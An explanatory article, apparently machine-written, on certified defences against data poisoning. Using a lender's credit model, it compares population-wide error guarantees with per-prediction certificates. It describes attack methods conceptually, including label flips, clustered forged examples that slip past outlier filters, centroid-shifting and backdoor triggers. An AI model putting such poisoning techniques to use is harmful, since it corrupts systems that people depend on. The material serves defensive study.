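# Certified defences against data poisoning: guarantees for a population, guarantees for each person, and what they cost in accuracy

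## Poisoned training data and what it means to certify a defence

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of the examples a machine-learning system learns from so that the trained system makes errors the attacker wants. According to NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, the first known case was in 2006 and targeted software that generates detection signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and models of loans and drug doses. They have also proposed many defences, a few of which are certified, meaning that they come with a proven limit on what a stated amount of tampering can achieve.

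### A lender that learns from past loans

Suppose a lender wants to predict which loan applicants will repay and which will default. It has records of 10,000 old loans. Each record, or example, contains what the lender knew when the applicant applied (income, existing debts, the purpose of the loan) and whether the loan was repaid. The facts known at the time are the example's *features*, and the outcome is its *label*. Together, the records form the *training set*. A training algorithm uses them to produce a *classifier*, a rule that predicts the label from the features with few mistakes. When someone new applies, the lender runs the classifier on their features and approves or refuses the loan based on the predicted label.

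One real collection of this kind is a public file of 887,383 loans made through Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, with 75 features for each loan. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) took their loan data from this file for *Manipulating Machine Learning*.

The lender tests the classifier on old loans that were kept out of training, because a classifier could match the outcomes of its training loans by memorising them. These held-out loans are the *test set*, and the share whose known outcomes the classifier predicts correctly is its accuracy. If the classifier gets 100 of 2,000 test loans wrong, its accuracy is 95%.

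The test set stands in for the *test distribution*, which describes all the people who might apply and how often each kind of applicant appears. Learning theory usually assumes that training examples and future cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is why a lender can expect lessons from old loans to apply to new ones. Poisoning breaks this assumption. The applicants still come from the original distribution, but the training set is no longer a set of independent draws from it, as Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) note in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*.

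### How the data go bad

An attacker rarely has direct access to a company's training database, but can often contribute to it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives the example of malware collections, which take in samples from outside, including samples that an attacker has prepared. For a system that trains on user data, opening a user account may be enough. For data from the web, *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, cites a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M (40,000 of 400 million images) by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to.

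In lending, the obvious target is the record of who defaulted. A survey of AI in finance, *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), describes how an attacker might flip the default labels on chosen past borrowers, so that the resulting model approves risky loans or turns away sound borrowers. The survey also reports an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels at random cut the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%.

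The damage varies a good deal with the data, however. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned models that predict a numerical value. By controlling a fifth of the training data, they changed the median patient's predicted dose of the blood thinner warfarin by 139% in one type of model. Their attacks did less damage when the task was to predict interest rates on Lending Club loans, because the simple linear models they used fitted the loan data poorly even before it was poisoned.

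### Many errors, or one

In an *untargeted attack*, the attacker wants the classifier to be wrong as often as possible. A competitor, for example, might want to make the lender's model useless, and would not care which applicants it misjudged. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline for everybody.

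A *targeted attack* tries to change the prediction for one known person or test example. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training set to get his own application approved. Someone could use the same method to get a particular neighbour refused. The attacker knows which application matters and can choose every change to the data to affect it, while the bank does not know which one it is.

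Untargeted poisoning is easier for the lender to notice than a targeted attack, because it usually lowers ordinary performance figures. A targeted attack may barely change them. One altered decision among 2,000 test loans shifts accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, and the attacker's application will probably not be in the test set at all. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". Some attacks fall between the two and target everyone in a subgroup, such as all applicants from one town.

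### What the attacker can change, and how much

A *label flip* changes the recorded answer of a training example but not its other details. In the lender's files, a loan that defaulted might be marked "repaid", while the borrower, income and debts stay the same. Label flips are most plausible where outsiders supply the labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) mentions spam filters, which learn from the messages that users mark as junk. To flip a loan's label, an attacker would need access to the repayment records, perhaps through an employee or an outside firm that reports on borrowers.

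Other attackers insert forged loans, delete real ones, or alter the features of existing records. Steinhardt and colleagues allow their attacker only to insert data, arguing that working systems constantly take in new data, whereas changing stored data would require a break-in. An attacker who can alter features but has no control over labels can still do harm through a clean-label attack, in which each poisoned example looks correctly labelled, so the tampering is harder to spot.

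No useful classifier could withstand an attacker who can rewrite the entire training set, so every analysis fixes a *budget*, the number or fraction of training examples the attacker can change. With a 1% budget, the attacker can change 100 of the lender's 10,000 loans. Researchers mostly consider small budgets. Jagielski and colleagues stopped at 20%, reasoning that an attacker can realistically control only a small part of the data and that it may be impossible to learn an accurate model when much more of the data is corrupt.

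Papers do not always measure an attacker's budget in the same units. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) counts flipped labels, so one flip uses one unit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same count when it considers label flips alone. For its broader attacker, who may change the data in any way, it counts insertions and deletions, so a flip uses two units because it amounts to removing the old record and inserting a new one. Percentages can also mislead, because they depend on whether the total includes the forged records. If an attacker adds 2,500 forged loans to 10,000 genuine ones, the forgeries equal 25% of the original data but 20% of the data that the lender trains on.

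### A different threat: tampering at the moment of decision

An applicant can also seek a better decision by misstating something on the application form, which changes the input but leaves the training data and the classifier as they were. Researchers call this *evasion*. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) studies evasion in peer-to-peer lending by applicants who adjust the figures they submit. Evasion also happens on a large scale outside laboratories. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks to claim unemployment benefits, some by people wearing masks or using faked video.

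Protection against evasion does not guarantee protection against poisoning, or vice versa. A proof about evasion concerns how far someone could alter one application before the decision changed, while a proof about poisoning concerns how many training examples someone could change with the application held fixed. A lender with strong protection against poisoning could still approve a loan because of an invented salary. Some attacks, known as backdoors, combine the two threats. The attacker poisons the training data so that the classifier reacts to a hidden mark, and later puts that mark on the input. The guarantees discussed from here on cover only poisoning.

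### Tested and certified

Steinhardt and colleagues argue that a defence's success against known attacks gives no assurance about new ones, because the range of possible attacks is nearly limitless. This is their objection to the natural way of checking a defence, in which a tester poisons clean data by every method in the literature, trains the defended classifier on the result, and measures its errors.

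A year later, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same three researchers tested five defences that work by discarding training examples that look out of place (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). All the existing attacks they tried failed, so by the usual standard the defences would have looked successful. The researchers then designed three new attacks with these defences in mind. By adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%.

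One of their attacks defeated a common cleaning method that throws out any example far from its nearest neighbours. They placed the poisoned examples close together, so that each one had near neighbours. The method was sound enough against stray errors, but it failed against an attacker who knew the rule and could coordinate all of the bad examples.

Let $S$ be the clean training set and $B_r(S)$ the collection of every training set that an attacker could produce from $S$ with at most $r$ changes. To *certify* a defence is to prove that some stated limit on the damage holds for every training set in $B_r(S)$, whereas testing tries only a few of them. Checking them one at a time is infeasible because there are more than $10^{241}$ ways to choose exactly 100 labels to flip among the lender's 10,000 loans. The proof has to come from the way the classifier is built, so most certified defences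 alter the training method.

Testing is still useful alongside proof. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage it caused, and a certificate sets a limit on how bad the worst case can be. When the two figures are close, the lender knows roughly how bad the worst case is. A large gap means that either the attack was weak or the certified limit was too loose, and it may be hard to tell which.

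The proofs usually assume that the attacker knows all the training data and the training method. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is out. A certificate covers only the changes specified in its theorem. A lender with a proof against 100 label flips has no proof against 101, and none against forged loan records added to the data unless the theorem also covers insertions. The limit on damage may apply to the average error over all applicants or to the decision about one of them.

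### The digits 1 and 7

Much of the evidence on these defences comes from classifying handwritten digits, a task far removed from lending. The MNIST dataset consists of greyscale images of these digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 features per image. MNIST 1/7 keeps only the ones and sevens, with 13,007 images for training and 2,163 for testing, and the classifier has to tell the two digits apart. A poisoning budget of 1% is 130 training images.

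Biggio and colleagues used this pair in 2012, along with 9 against 8 and 4 against 0. They chose digits because a reader can see what the attack does. They started with an image of a 7 labelled "1" and used an algorithm to adjust its pixels to do the most harm. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. In the runs they showed across the three pairs, adding a single such image to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

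The task is also practical. With two classes, a label can only flip to the other class, which keeps the mathematics simple, and the data are small enough to retrain a classifier many times. Researchers also reused the pair out of habit. Steinhardt and colleagues used it in 2017, and Rosenfeld and colleagues followed their example so that their results would be on a familiar task. But the digits are relatively easy to defend because ones and sevens form well-separated groups. Steinhardt and colleagues found a set of film reviews, where the groups overlap, much easier to attack. Success on the digits is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on messier records such as loans.

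Rosenfeld and colleagues argued that a guarantee for each individual suits decisions about loans and parole better than a guarantee for the population, and they built a classifier that provides one. On MNIST 1/7, with no tampering, their classifier reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an undefended classifier. What does the person awaiting a decision gain from such a guarantee, and is it worth the lost accuracy?

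## Guarantees about the error rate over a whole population

A lender might be content with a limit on its total mistakes: whatever an attacker does within the budget, the classifier will misjudge at most 5% of applicants. This is a *population guarantee*. To state it exactly, let $A$ be the lender's training method, so that $A(S')$ is the classifier it produces from a training set $S'$. Let $P$ be the test distribution, and let the *loss* $\ell$ be a penalty for each prediction. The method has a population guarantee of $b$ against $r$ changes if

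$$\max_{S' \in B_r(S)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(A(S');x,y)\big] \;\le\; b .$$

Even if the attacker picks the most harmful training set in $B_r(S)$, the average loss over everyone who might apply stays at or below $b$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. The clean set $S$ is a random sample, and any method can produce a poor model from an unlucky sample, so theorems of this kind usually hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

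The certificates that Steinhardt and colleagues computed in 2017 are population guarantees, although they hold only approximately.

### A filter and a linear classifier

The attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ forged examples to the $n$ clean ones. On MNIST 1/7, a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$ allows 3,902 forged images, or 23% of the combined training set. The defender deletes outliers and fits a linear classifier to the rest.

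To find outliers, the defender uses the *centroid* of each class, the average of the examples with that label. A "sphere" test discards any example too far from the centroid of its own class. A "slab" test measures distance only along the line that joins the two centroids, because that is the direction in which the classes differ. The examples that could pass both tests form the *feasible set* $F$. The attacker gains nothing by adding points outside $F$, since the filter would remove them.

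The linear classifier multiplies each feature in $x$ by a weight in $\theta$ and adds up the results, and the sign of the total decides the class. Training minimises the total *hinge loss*, $\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\,1-y\langle\theta,x\rangle)$, where $y$ is the label, coded as $+1$ or $-1$. This loss is zero for an example well on the correct side of the decision boundary, and at least 1 for every misclassified example. The average hinge loss therefore cannot be lower than the error rate, so an upper bound on the average loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

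### One ceiling for every attack

The classifier's loss on new cases should be close to its average loss on the clean training data. No loss is negative, so adding the losses on the poisoned examples cannot lower that figure. Limiting the total loss on clean and poisoned data together is therefore enough to limit the loss on the clean data.

This total is what training minimises. Whatever other weights $\theta$ one cares to name, the trained classifier's total on the same data is no higher than the total for $\theta$. And for fixed weights the worst possible attack is simple: find the feasible example with the highest loss and add $\varepsilon n$ copies of it. This gives

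$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $D_c$ is the clean training data. Suppose some set of weights has an average loss of 0.04 on the clean digits, and no feasible example could cost it more than 0.1. With 30% poison the ceiling is $0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.07$, so no attack could push the error rate above 7%.

Every choice of $\theta$ gives a valid ceiling, and the lowest ceiling is the solution of a minimax problem in which the attacker picks examples to raise the loss and the defender picks weights to reduce it. Steinhardt and colleagues solve it by *online learning*, a family of methods that update a model after each new example without assuming anything about where the examples come from. Their algorithm starts with all weights at zero. In each round it finds the feasible example with the highest loss under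 the current weights, records $U(\theta)$, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that example. After $\varepsilon n$ rounds, the lowest recorded value is the certificate.

The algorithm also produces an attack, which consists of the examples it found along the way. An attacker can cause at least the loss that results from training on these examples, so the worst-case loss on the combined data lies between this loss and the certificate. The gap is at most the learner's average *regret*, the amount by which its running losses exceed those of the best fixed weights in hindsight. Average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, and on both image datasets in the study the attack's loss came close to the certificate.

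The argument needs a convex loss, which has no poor local minimum for training to get stuck in. A neural network's loss is not convex, so an attacker could steer training into a bad solution, and the ceiling would no longer be valid.

### The two assumptions

One assumption is that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new cases. This assumption fails when the model overfits. A classifier with many weights can fit the clean training examples and still misclassify new ones, and an attacker might push it towards such a solution. The training loss and the ceiling would then stay low while the error rate among applicants rose.

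Steinhardt and colleagues prevent this by limiting the size of the weights. The difference between training loss and test loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But Koh and colleagues later found that tighter limits can make a classifier easier to poison, because it is less able to fit the few poisoned examples. They also pointed out that datasets with about as many features as examples make it easier for an attacker to exploit overfitting. Dogfish, for example, has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features each.

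The bound also assumes that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data. The proof treats the defender as if he trained on every clean example, but he trains only on those that pass the filter. If the filter removes unusual but genuine borrowers who would have changed the fit, the lender's classifier differs from the one in the proof, and the ceiling does not apply to it. A defender may be tempted to filter too hard, because a stricter filter shrinks $F$ and lowers the calculated ceiling, but it also makes the assumption behind the ceiling less plausible. Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that remove 30% of the data, which seems too much to remove without affecting the classifier.

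The calculation is also limited in practice because it needs the clean data, and a lender worried about poisoning does not know which of its records are clean. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend their bounds for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

### What the attacks achieved

The first experiments used an *oracle* filter, which is given the true centroids of the two classes. No real defender knows them, but if an oracle filter fails, a real one is unlikely to do better. Later experiments used a filter that computes the centroids from the poisoned data, as a real defender would have to.

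| Data | Centroids | Poison added | Error without attack | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | true (oracle) | 30% | about 1% | 4% or less |
| Dogfish | true (oracle) | 30% | about 1% | 4% or less |
| IMDB film reviews | true (oracle) | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST 1/7 | learned from poisoned data | 30% | about 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | learned from poisoned data | 30% | about 1% | 22% |

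With the oracle filter, the certified ceilings were 7% for MNIST 1/7 and 10% for Dogfish, which is low for such a large budget. Simpler attacks, such as adding copies of clean images with the opposite label, did less damage than the attack the algorithm found.

The IMDB reviews are harder to defend partly because they have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most of these words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. An attacker can load a forged review with irrelevant words and still get it past the filter. The ceiling was also loose for text, well above anything the attack achieved. Koh and colleagues later attacked filters learned from the poisoned data and raised the error on the same reviews to 29% with the same 3% budget.

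The 40% error on MNIST 1/7 is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The attack places many forged images at one carefully chosen point, which pulls a class centroid towards it. This tilts the line between the centroids and the slab around that line, so points that the oracle would have rejected now pass. With at most 5% poison, the centroids cannot move as far, and the worst-case training loss stayed at 0.12. A lender could get closer to the oracle by computing its centroids only from loans it had checked by hand, provided it had enough of them.

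The good results are partly due to the digits themselves. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, attacked undefended linear classifiers. With 3% poison, the best attack raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST 1/7 and by 31.9 on the Enron spam collection. To explain the difference, they proved a bound much like $U(\theta)$, with one term for the loss on clean data and another for the worst example the attacker may insert. The first term is small when the classes lie far apart relative to their spread, a ratio they measured as 6.25 for the digits and 1.18 for the emails. The second term is small when the attacker's choice of examples is tightly limited, as with pixels, whose values must lie between 0 and 1.

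The study includes one dataset about people, a file of census records called Adult. Poisoning raised the error rate on this dataset by only 3.2 percentage points, but the rate was already 21.5% without poisoning. A population guarantee for such data could be valid and still allow more than one wrong decision in five.

### Robust regression

Statisticians worked on corrupted data long before anyone called it poisoning. Much of this work concerns *regression*, which predicts a number, such as a loss in dollars, instead of a class. The usual model is $y=\langle\beta,x\rangle+\text{noise}$ with unknown coefficients $\beta$. An adversary inspects the sample and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points, choosing which ones. Some theorems show that an algorithm recovers nearly the right coefficients, and others show that its expected loss is close to the best possible.

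Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, gave a guarantee on expected loss. They start by searching for a large subset of the data that a linear function fits well. The clean examples form one such subset, but a badly wrong function could fit another subset, part clean and part forged, even better. They rule this out by assuming that the features are *hypercontractive*, meaning that for every weighted sum of the features, the average fourth power is at most a constant times the square of the average square. Roughly, no small group of extreme cases may account for most of the variation. The excess loss then grows with the square root of the corrupted fraction, so quadrupling that fraction about doubles the excess allowed. They show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

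They also prove that some assumption of this sort is necessary. Suppose 1% of borrowers have enormous loans that follow their own pattern. An attacker who can replace 1% of the records can replace all of theirs, and then no algorithm could learn the pattern. Because the loss is the squared error, these few borrowers could dominate the average loss.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives a more practical method. It first trains a model in the ordinary way, then computes each example's *gradient*, which measures how that example would change the model's weights. Forged examples can do serious harm only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction, so Sever finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes examples with extreme values along it, and trains again. If the clean gradients are not too spread out, the theoretical error does not grow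 with the number of features. The simpler filters of 2017 lack this property, and Diakonikolas and colleagues call them brittle in high dimensions. On the Enron emails with 1% poison, Sever's measured (not certified) error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other outlier filters and 3% on clean data.

Since then, theorists have weakened the assumptions. In *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) obtained efficient, near-optimal robust regression for every *subgaussian* distribution, one whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a bell curve. This class is broad, but extreme values tend to be more common in incomes and loan sizes.

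Important questions remain open even for features that follow a bell curve exactly. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026), about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for the best possible accuracy with $d$ features and a budget of $\varepsilon$, but the known method takes exponential time. Practical running times with near-optimal accuracy require about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For the Lending Club loans, which have 75 features, a 1% budget gives 750,000 and 56 million examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The number of loans in the file lies between the two.

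Their own algorithm is fast and needs about $d/\varepsilon^4$ examples. At a 1% budget, this is fewer than $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ only when there are more than about 10,000 features. Its error is also larger, growing with $\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ measures how much more the features vary in their most variable direction than in their least variable one. The theorem covers only budgets below roughly $1/\kappa$, which is small when some features nearly duplicate others. Adil and colleagues give evidence that fast algorithms with limited data cannot easily avoid this restriction. At larger budgets, such algorithms may do little better than always guessing zero.

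There is similar work on linear classifiers, some of which uses *sum-of-squares* methods, which turn short algebraic proofs into algorithms. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) traces the model of malicious noise back to Kearns and Li in 1993. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) gives an algorithm for learning classifiers that depend on only a few of many features. The algorithm tolerates a constant fraction of malicious examples, and the amount of data it needs depends mainly on the number of relevant features.

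It is doubtful how much of this protection holds outside the theorems. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that the assumptions behind provable regression defences, including Sever, usually fail in practice when attackers try to avoid detection. They built attacks that do less damage per forged example but are harder to detect. These attacks got past existing defences even though the attacker didn't know which one was in use, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. They also object that most defences require the defender to know what fraction of the data is poisoned, which real defenders rarely know.

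### Five hundred wrong decisions

A population guarantee has the advantage of covering correctness, whereas an individual certificate can be attached to a wrong prediction. If the lender can prove an error rate of at most 5% under attack, at least 95% of its decisions are right on average.

A guarantee of this kind can also require little loss of accuracy, because the defender needs to limit only the average error and can often do this by training an ordinary classifier on most of the data. Suya and colleagues found that the sphere and slab filter raised the clean error on the Enron emails from 2.9% to 3.2%. The filter gave little protection, however, since an attack could still raise the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% for the unfiltered classifier. Klivans and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy can disappear. If some linear function fits the clean data perfectly, their algorithm's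 error approaches zero despite the corruption. However, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that an earlier general-purpose robust method performed significantly worse than ordinary training even on clean data.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the lender with the 5% guarantee. The guarantee allows 500 wrong decisions on average, and chance could move the count by about forty in either direction. It does not specify which applicants they affect. All 500 could be sound borrowers whom the lender refuses, and they could all come from the same town. An attacker who wants a particular neighbour refused needs only one of these errors. Steinhardt and colleagues did not try to prevent such targeted attacks, since they studied only denial of service.

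The 5% figure also doesn't limit how many people an attacker could choose from. One poisoned training set might produce wrong decisions for the first 500 applicants, another for the next 500, and so on. Twenty such sets would cover all 10,000 applicants, each staying within the 5% limit. The attacker can use only one set, so he can harm at most 500 people, but he can choose which 500. To protect a particular applicant, the lender would need a proof that no training set within the attacker's budget changes that applicant's result.

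## Guarantees about one prediction

A proof that no training set within the attacker's budget would change a particular applicant's result is an *individual certificate*. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who introduced these certificates for data poisoning, call them "pointwise". Write $A(S)(x)$ for the decision that the lender's training method reaches about an applicant with features $x$ after learning from the training set $S$. The decision has a certificate against $r$ changes if the lender can prove that

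$$A(S')(x)=A(S)(x)\quad\text{for every } S'\in B_r(S).$$

A decision's *certified radius* is the largest $r$ for which the lender has a proof. If a refusal has a certified radius of 40 label flips, flipping the labels of any 40 or fewer of the 10,000 old loans would not have turned it into an approval. The next applicant's decision might have a radius of 3 or 0.

The formula assumes that training on the same data always gives the same predictions. Many training methods use random numbers, so two runs on identical data can give different predictions for the same applicant, even without an attack. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore fixes the random choices in advance. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) does the same in its main definition, and assumes that the attacker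 knows those choices.

A certified radius is a lower bound on how many changes a prediction can withstand. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines the *stability radius* as the smallest number of changes that would alter the output. The certified radius is always below that number, sometimes far below. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested an ensemble of 16 models. The ensemble could never certify more than 8 changes, but a backdoor attack that poisoned 32 of its 1.28 million training images succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 70% against a single undefended model.

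The gap can be closed for some classifiers. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) compute the exact answer for very wide neural networks, so a failed certificate means that a successful attack exists. In the Karate Club, a small social network, they found a single label flip that cut one model's accuracy by 50%.

### The worst case and the average

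A population guarantee limits the average loss after the worst single attack. Individual certificates deal with the worst attack on each person separately, and any averaging over people comes afterwards. The order matters:

$$\max_{S'\in B_r(S)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(A(S');x,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{S'\in B_r(S)}\ell(A(S');x,y)\Big].$$

The reason is that under any poisoned training set, including the most harmful one, each person's loss is at most that person's worst possible loss. The average loss is therefore at most the average of these worst losses, which Gao and colleagues call the targeted poisoning risk.

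Accuracy across a population can be guaranteed to stay high even when no individual prediction is guaranteed. Suppose 100 people apply to a lender that predicts each outcome by copying the label of the most similar past loan. All 100 predictions are correct, and each depends on a different past loan. An attacker who can flip one label can reverse the decision on any one applicant, but the other 99 predictions stay correct.

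After any one attack, the lender makes at most one mistake in 100, so the left-hand side is 1%. But for every applicant there is an attack that reverses the decision, so the right-hand side is 100%. The lender could truthfully advertise an error rate of at most 1% under attack even though every applicant has a certified radius of zero.

A set of individual certificates does imply a limit on the total damage. Researchers usually summarise a classifier's radii by its *certified accuracy* at a given budget, which is the share of test cases that it classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that budget. If certified accuracy on 2,000 test loans is 80% at 50 flips, no attack with 50 flips can reduce accuracy on those loans below 80%.

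### One poisoned training set for everybody

This limit is often pessimistic. Certified accuracy leaves out a test case if any attack within the budget might change its prediction, even if each case needs a different attack. For the 100 applicants, certified accuracy at one flip is 0%, although no attack makes more than one correct decision wrong. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* that certifying each case separately amounts to assuming that the attacker can use the whole budget again for every case. In practice, a lender usually trains a classifier once and uses it on everyone, so the attacker has to choose one poisoned training set.

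*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) illustrates the difference with two test examples. Its classifier, radius nearest neighbours, finds all the training examples within a fixed distance of a test example and predicts the most common label among them. An attacker who can poison three training examples can make the classifier mislabel either test example, but not both. Certifying the examples individually therefore gives a certified accuracy of zero, while *joint certification*, which works out how many predictions a single attack could change, gives one half.

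For example, suppose the two test examples have different predicted labels, and each label leads its rival by five votes. Replacing one training example can switch a vote from the leading label to its rival, which cuts the lead by two. Three replacements are therefore enough to overturn either prediction.

The attacker cannot overturn both predictions. Each training example has only one label, so removing it takes a vote from at most one of the two leading labels. Even if all three new examples counted against both predictions, each lead would fall only to two. The attacker would then have to remove at least two supporting votes from each prediction, or four in all, but he can remove only three.

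The gain from joint certification varies a good deal. Lai and colleagues sorted research papers by topic, using ten labelled examples for each of five topics. With four poisoned examples, certified accuracy on the CiteSeer collection was 15% when predictions were certified individually and 31% when they were certified jointly. On the Cora collection, the figures were 24% and 41%. Each comparison used the same classifier, data and attacker's budget, and only the method of counting differed. With five poisoned examples, neither method could certify any predictions.

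Chen and colleagues found a smaller gain on the Bank dataset, where an ensemble of 20 models classified 10,000 test cases. If an attacker can insert or delete one training record, individual certificates show that up to 401 predictions could change, whereas joint certification shows that at most 282 can change together. For five records, these limits are 5,314 and 5,070, so the reduction from joint certification falls from 30% to about 5%. An attacker who can alter more records has many more attacks to choose from, and one of them is likely to change most of the exposed predictions at once.

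Joint certification can take a lot of computation because the attacker's best plan depends on all the test cases together. Chen and colleagues save time by splitting the test set into groups, finding the worst attack on each group, and adding up the damage. This is equivalent to letting the attacker choose a new attack for each group. Groups of one give individual certification, and larger groups give tighter results but take longer.

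The joint figure is better for a lender that wants to know its total exposure. It guarantees nothing to an individual applicant, because it counts the decisions that survive without identifying them. Joint certification of the 100 applicants would prove that at least 99 decisions survive any single flip, but the attacker could still choose whose decision to reverse.

### Stable decisions can be bad decisions

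If a lender refuses every applicant regardless of its training data, no change to that data can alter a decision, so the certified radius of every decision is unlimited. Rosenfeld and colleagues call such a constant classifier "infinitely robust" and include one in their graphs as a baseline. It is right half the time when the two classes are equally common.

A model that gives everyone the same answer can have a much higher certified accuracy when one class is more common. If 85% of applicants would repay, a lender that approves everybody has a certified accuracy of 85% however much data an attacker poisons, although it has learned nothing from its data. A certified accuracy of 80% for the same applicants would be worse than approving everybody.

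Real defences sometimes fail this sort of comparison. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) deals with classifiers that use the links between items, such as citations between papers. It reports that an earlier method's certificates against tampering with the links fell below the performance of an ordinary neural network, which ignores the links, so changing them cannot affect it.

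A population guarantee is harder to satisfy trivially because it limits the error rate itself. If 85% of applicants would repay, the lender that refuses everyone has an error rate of 85% with or without an attack, so no valid guarantee could set the limit below 85%.

A wrong prediction can also have an individual certificate. As Rosenfeld (2020) puts it in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." Suppose a lender refuses a creditworthy borrower, the refusal has a certified radius of 40 label flips, and an attacker had flipped 25 labels. The refusal is wrong, but the attacker did not cause it, because the lender would have refused her even if nobody had touched the records.

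The word "anyways" is accurate only if the lender keeps the same training method, since a different method might have approved her. Certifiable classifiers are usually less accurate than undefended ones on clean data, so some of their certified mistakes will be on cases that an undefended classifier would have got right.

The certificate also covers honest corrections. If the lender found and fixed 30 clerical errors in its labels, the borrower would still be refused, because the corrected training set is within 40 flips of the old one. The stability that protects a good decision from attack therefore also stops small label corrections from changing a bad one.

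Gao and colleagues separate stability from correctness by also defining robustness relative to the true label. By that measure, the borrower's refusal has a robustness of zero because it is wrong even without an attack, although its certified radius is still 40. They also consider a weaker certificate that need only be valid when the prediction is correct. But one usually cannot be sure which of a learner's predictions are correct, and existing methods already prove stability for both right and wrong predictions.

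When there are only two possible decisions, any change reverses the decision, but when there are more, an applicant may not mind some changes. Ghitu and Wicker, who study systems that write text, therefore distinguish stability from *validity*, which means that no attack within the budget can produce a particular harmful output. In their cleaning-advice example, a different opening word is harmless, but a recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia is not. An applicant with a loan offer might accept some uncertainty about the interest rate if the lender could prove that no attack would turn the offer into a refusal.

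### A radius of zero

Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend certificates for loans and parole because they provide "a guarantee for each individual". Their classifier does give each person a guarantee, but that guarantee may be empty. When the calculation cannot establish which label wins, the classifier still makes a prediction and reports a certified radius of zero. This certificate is valid, but it covers only the case in which nobody changes anything, and every repeatable classifier meets that standard even without a defence.

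How many people get a more useful guarantee depends on the attacker's budget. On the Dogfish photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 label flips. For the other 18.7% of test photographs, the prediction was either wrong or had a certified radius below 23. By contrast, 23 flips were enough to change the undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99% of the photographs.

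The protection is also uneven. Rosenfeld and colleagues' method bases each prediction on a kind of majority vote, and the radius grows with the winning margin, so clear cases get the largest radii. Borderline applicants tend to get small radii, and they are also likely to be the easiest targets for an attacker.

### Why stability needs no assumption about the applicants

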